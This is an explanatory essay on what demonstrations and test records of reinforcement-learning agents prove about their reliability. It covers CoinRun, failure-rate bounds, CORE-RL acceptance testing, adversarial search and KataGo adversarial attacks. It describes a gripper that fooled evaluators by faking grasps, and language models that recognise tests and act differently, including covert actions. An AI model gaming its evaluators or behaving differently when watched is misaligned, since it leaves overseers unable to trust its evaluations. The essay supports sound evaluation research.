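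It is also hard to identify which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. This is evidence from inside the system that the critic had not learned to associate the coin with reward. The estimates also suggested that the agent would stay at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic guides the agent's learning but does not choose its actions, so the agent may not act as the critic's estimates suggest.

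Since the critic's estimates ignore coins, a highlight reel would probably leave out the moment when the agent runs past one.

### Rewarded for looking right

In CoinRun, the game awarded the points, and nobody's opinion of the footage affected the training. In other cases, people who watch footage supply the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning each clip a total reward R, with

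P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have totals of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise this predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. If evaluators can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, both earn the same reward, and the agent may settle on whichever is easier to learn. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The post gives no figures, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

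The CoinRun footage misled viewers by accident, because nobody had filmed the right situation, whereas the gripper's training favoured whatever convinced the people watching. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the gripper grasped the object. More clips from the same camera would not help and could make the problem worse, because every time an evaluator mistakes a fake grasp for a real one, the reward for faking gets stronger.

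Frequent human feedback corrects mistakes that people can see. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Anyone comparing later clips could have noticed this and preferred clips in which the agent scored, whereas evaluators missed the fake grasp because it looked like a real one.

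A second camera would show what the gripper is really doing. But if developers also trained the agent on judgements made from the second camera, they would be selecting for behaviour that looks right from both angles. A camera angle is a much better check if it plays no part in training. Selection for appearance can also happen after training, for instance if a developer has several finished policies and releases the one whose clips people trust most.

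Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They also had new models write the next reply in real past conversations. GPT-5.2 mistook these simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Misbehaviour rates in the simulated replies were generally within a factor of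 two to five of those after release, though one forecast was 21 times too low. Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. Research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models studied. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in use unless someone has compared the two.

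### Which errors more footage would expose

More footage from the same conditions exposes occasional errors, such as a Breakout agent missing the ball, but not an agent that plays well there for the wrong reason. Footage from different conditions is enough to expose the CoinRun agent's problem if the coin is away from the end of the level. If people will use the agent in levels with coins in many places, a large random sample of those levels would show the problem even if no one suspected it.

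The agent with real hints is harder to detect because the hints appear in every frame of ordinary play. Someone has to change them deliberately and see how the agent's play changes. Testers also have to edit the score display in Amidar deliberately, because it always counts up in normal play. Few people would think of doing this if the saliency map had not highlighted the score. Internal evidence is useful here because it can suggest what to change, even when it can't predict the result.

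For the gripper, the missing evidence may be a measurement, such as whether the object leaves the table when the arm rises, instead of a video. For an agent that recognises tests, the missing evidence is a record of its behaviour in real use, or in a simulation it can't distinguish from real use. Evidence from inside the agent can also help by showing whether it distinguishes the simulation from real use.

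A passenger or a buyer with only recordings cannot run most of these checks, because they require control over the agent or its surroundings. Either can still ask the developer what changed between recordings, and whether approval of similar recordings was part of the agent's reward.

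## What a run of faultless demonstrations proves

Suppose the developer answers these questions honestly, and the buyer learns that the ten recordings are a random sample of episodes from the conditions in which the policy will be used. If the agent succeeds in all ten, the buyer can calculate how often the policy might still fail.

### The bound on the failure rate

If a policy fails in a share p of all episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy that fails 40% of the time, the chance of ten clean episodes is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the buyer can practically rule such a policy out. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the chance is about 35%, so the buyer can't rule it out after ten clean episodes.

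By the usual convention, the buyer rules out every failure rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a policy failing once in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
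| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. Ten episodes without a failure are therefore almost no evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000 attempts, which would be far too high for a car that makes several trips a day.

Ten random episodes can still be useful when the policies differ a lot. In the earlier example, half the policies succeeded 95% of the time and half 60%, while the person working alone succeeded 80% of the time. Suppose this person relies on a policy only if it fails at most once in ten random episodes. They will accept 91% of the good policies and 5% of the bad ones, and succeed 86.4% of the time overall, close to the 87.5% they would achieve if they knew which policies were good. Requiring a faultless run would lower their success rate to 84.4%, because 40% of the good policies fail at least once in ten episodes.

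The bound also requires independent episodes. On the gridworld, repeated runs from one square are identical, so ten of them count as one observation. Three hundred clips from a single drive share the same road and weather, so the buyer learns much less from them than from clips from 300 separate drives.

### Clips that somebody selected

The formula assumes that chance alone decided which episodes the buyer saw. Suppose instead that a developer records 30 episodes of a policy that fails half the time, and shows the buyer only ten successes. The chance of recording at least ten successes is 98%, so this policy is almost as likely as a perfect one to produce a faultless reel. The reel therefore gives the buyer hardly any evidence of which policy produced it.

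Selection can also be less obvious. A developer might record random episodes in batches of ten, discard any batch that contains a failure, and present the first clean one. If the policy fails 26% of the time, a single batch has a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of the first 20 batches is clean is 64%.

Choosing hard cases, as REACT tends to, makes failures look more common than they are. But a tester can correct for this if they know how likely each situation was to enter the sample. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, estimate the failure rate as

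(1/n) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · c,

where x is the starting situation, p(x) is its probability in ordinary use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and c is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. A failure in a situation that the tester chose more often than it would normally occur counts for less.

Suppose the gridworld agent fails from 4 of the 81 squares, and each square is equally likely in use. A tester who suspects these four starts the agent on one of them half the time, so each is chosen with probability 1/8 instead of 1/81. Each failure is therefore weighted by (1/81) / (1/8) = 8/81, or about 0.099. If the agent fails in five of ten episodes, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.099 / 10, or about 4.9%, which matches the true rate of 4 in 81. The estimate is correct on average even if the tester suspects the wrong squares, as long as every square where the agent can fail has some chance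 of being chosen.

Highlight reels and REACT's demonstrations can't be corrected in this way, because their algorithms keep the highest-scoring cases instead of drawing cases with known probabilities.

For the clips to count as evidence about the failure rate, the presenter would have to disclose three things:

- how they chose the clips, for example at random, from the successes, or by an importance score;
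- how many episodes they chose from and how many of those failed, including discarded batches;
- the conditions of the recordings, such as the starting positions, the surrounding traffic and the version of the policy.

A useful caption might read: "We ran this version 300 times on randomly chosen customer routes, and it failed twice. These ten clips include both failures." A buyer could then calculate a 95% upper bound of about 2.1% on the failure rate. The choice of clips would no longer affect the estimate, because it would come from the count of failures in all 300 runs.

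### CORE-RL, an acceptance test for black-box policies

A buyer who can run the policy doesn't have to trust the developer's count. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for policies that suppliers deliver as a sealed program or an online service. The buyer sends observations to the policy and gets actions back, and needs no access to the policy's neural network or Q-values. One example is a telecoms operator that buys network-control policies from several companies.

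GS and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 independent episodes in each setting. Some settings were normal, while others added noise to the observations or actions, delayed the controls, or changed the simulator's physics or layout. They counted the failures, calculated an upper bound on the failure rate, and passed the policy in that setting if the bound was at most 5%.

Their bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, extends the earlier formula to runs that include failures. If the policy fails k times in N episodes, the bound is the rate p at which

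P(k or fewer failures in N episodes) = δ,

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With no failures, this becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ. GS and colleagues set δ at 10%, or 90% confidence, and divided it by the number of settings they tested together. Without this correction, a policy tested in many settings could easily pass one of them by luck.

For a single setting, they calculate that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5%. The number of episodes needed rises to 77 with one failure, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100. A long record that includes failures can therefore support the same claim as a short, faultless one.

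GS and colleagues count task failures and safety failures separately. An episode is a task failure if the agent doesn't complete the task, a safety failure if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget of 100, and an overall failure if either happens. The distinction matters because an agent can stay within its safety budget by ending the episode early, or complete every task while behaving dangerously. One policy for a simulated car had no task failures but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. A policy for a walking robot failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the budget in 99.8%. Someone who watched clips of this robot completing its task could easily miss the safety failures.

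Another policy for the car, trained with a penalty for safety costs, came close to the 5% limit:

| Control delay | Task failures | Safety failures | Failures overall | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 0.0513 | Fail |
| One step | 1.71% | 2.46% | 4.12% | 0.0462 | Pass |

Without a delay, the policy failed the test even though its observed failure rate was 4.60%, below the 5% limit. Its true rate may also be below the limit, but 10,000 episodes weren't enough to rule out a rate above it. About 17,000 episodes would be enough if the observed rate stayed the same.

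Oddly, the policy passed with a delay and failed without one. If the delay made no difference, a gap this large between the two failure rates would occur by chance about one time in ten. The policy passed in seven of the nine settings with a delay and in none of the three without, which is the reverse of GS and colleagues' claim that it "is not reliable under delay perturbations". When a policy is this close to the limit, chance partly decides whether it passes, and a supplier who could repeat the test until it passed would be selecting evidence just as the developer who discards batches does.

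The certificate also applies only to the test's conditions and safety budget, and a buyer who reads only "pass" would know neither. When GS and colleagues added random noise to the car's observations, at 5% of their range, its failure rate rose from 4.6% to 74%. A mild change to the layout raised it to 19%. Averaged over a set of small disturbances, the upper bound for this policy fell from 46% with a safety budget of 25 to 5.2% with a budget of 100 and 2.3% with a budget of 250.

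### Failures too rare to find at random

Random testing becomes impractical when even very rare failures are unacceptable. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

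Uesato and colleagues searched for failures instead of waiting for them. A finished agent fails too rarely to learn from, so they trained a neural network to predict failures, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They then drew many starting situations at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

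They tested the search on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. They trained five agents for each task.

| Task | Median episodes to find a failure at random | Median episodes with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the standing task, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than that to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall.

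In another experiment, they compared 50 versions of the standing agent, saved at different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not show which of the 36 was most reliable. Using the failure predictor and the reweighting formula, the researchers chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may never direct the search to it, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. A buyer of a sealed policy also has no records of its training. But if a search that has worked well on similar agents finds no failures, that is better evidence of safety than the same number of successes in random trials.

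### A Go program that rarely seemed beatable

In the tests so far, the environment did not adapt to the agent's weaknesses. An opponent can steer the agent into situations where it fails, and the failure rate from ordinary use then no longer predicts how often it will fail.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

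The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often changes only one move before the capture. A reel of moments chosen by those estimates would probably have left the danger out.

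KataGo's ordinary games had not revealed the weakness either. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Once the adversary had found it, a Go expert on the team learned how to exploit it from records of the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

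Letting KataGo search more before each move didn't solve the problem. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, a search that takes over an hour on good home hardware.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 test games against the original adversary, even with little search. By the formula above, this puts its failure rate against that adversary below about 6%. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the new version, even though the new version was using much more search.

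In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' continued training of KataGo on attack positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and 64 are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

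| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held, but some made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports a similar drop for another attack, which won 65% of games against the December 2023 program at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

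Most of the reliable new attacks still captured a ring of stones, but varied its size or the stones inside it. People find these variations no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues found that the nine-round program had learned to handle particular versions of the attack, but that this did not carry over to slightly different ones. Someone who had watched it defeat earlier attacks again and again would naturally have concluded that it could now defend against rings in general.

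They suggest that training against many more attacks might eventually work, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. Finding enough attacks is harder, because attacking used 18 times as much computing power as defending over the nine rounds.

### Understanding without certification

People who design demonstrations could reply that all this misses the point, because they want to explain a policy, not certify it.

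Understanding a policy can support conclusions that the bound can't. The bound treats episodes like coin tosses and takes no account of what happens in them. If a viewer correctly infers from ten runs that the gridworld agent always takes the shortest path, they know what it will do from any of the 81 squares. Engineers similarly trust a bridge without watching thousands of lorries cross it, because they have a tested theory of how it carries weight.

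But the viewer's theory needs testing too, since a wrong theory can fit every recording. This happened with the agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin. One test is to have the viewer predict what the agent will do in randomly chosen episodes. If they are right 60 times in a row, the same formula puts their error rate below 4.9%. The viewers in the experiments described earlier were much less accurate than this. Professionals had years of KataGo's games to study and still did not foresee the attack.

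The reply works when the decision doesn't depend on how often the policy fails. A developer looking for faults needs only one clip of a car swerving into a barrier to know it can happen. A buyer choosing between two policies that have both passed adequate tests may want to know which drives more cautiously. The reply also works when somebody has measured the failure rate separately and the clips show what failures look like, so that a driver can recognise one in time.

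Clips of a policy's behaviour are inadequate as a person's main evidence for deciding whether to use the policy at all, because that decision depends on how often the policy fails and how much harm each failure does. The designers may not have intended the clips as proof that the policy is safe, but viewers can still be reassured by them, as the people who saw critical states in the driving study seem to have been.
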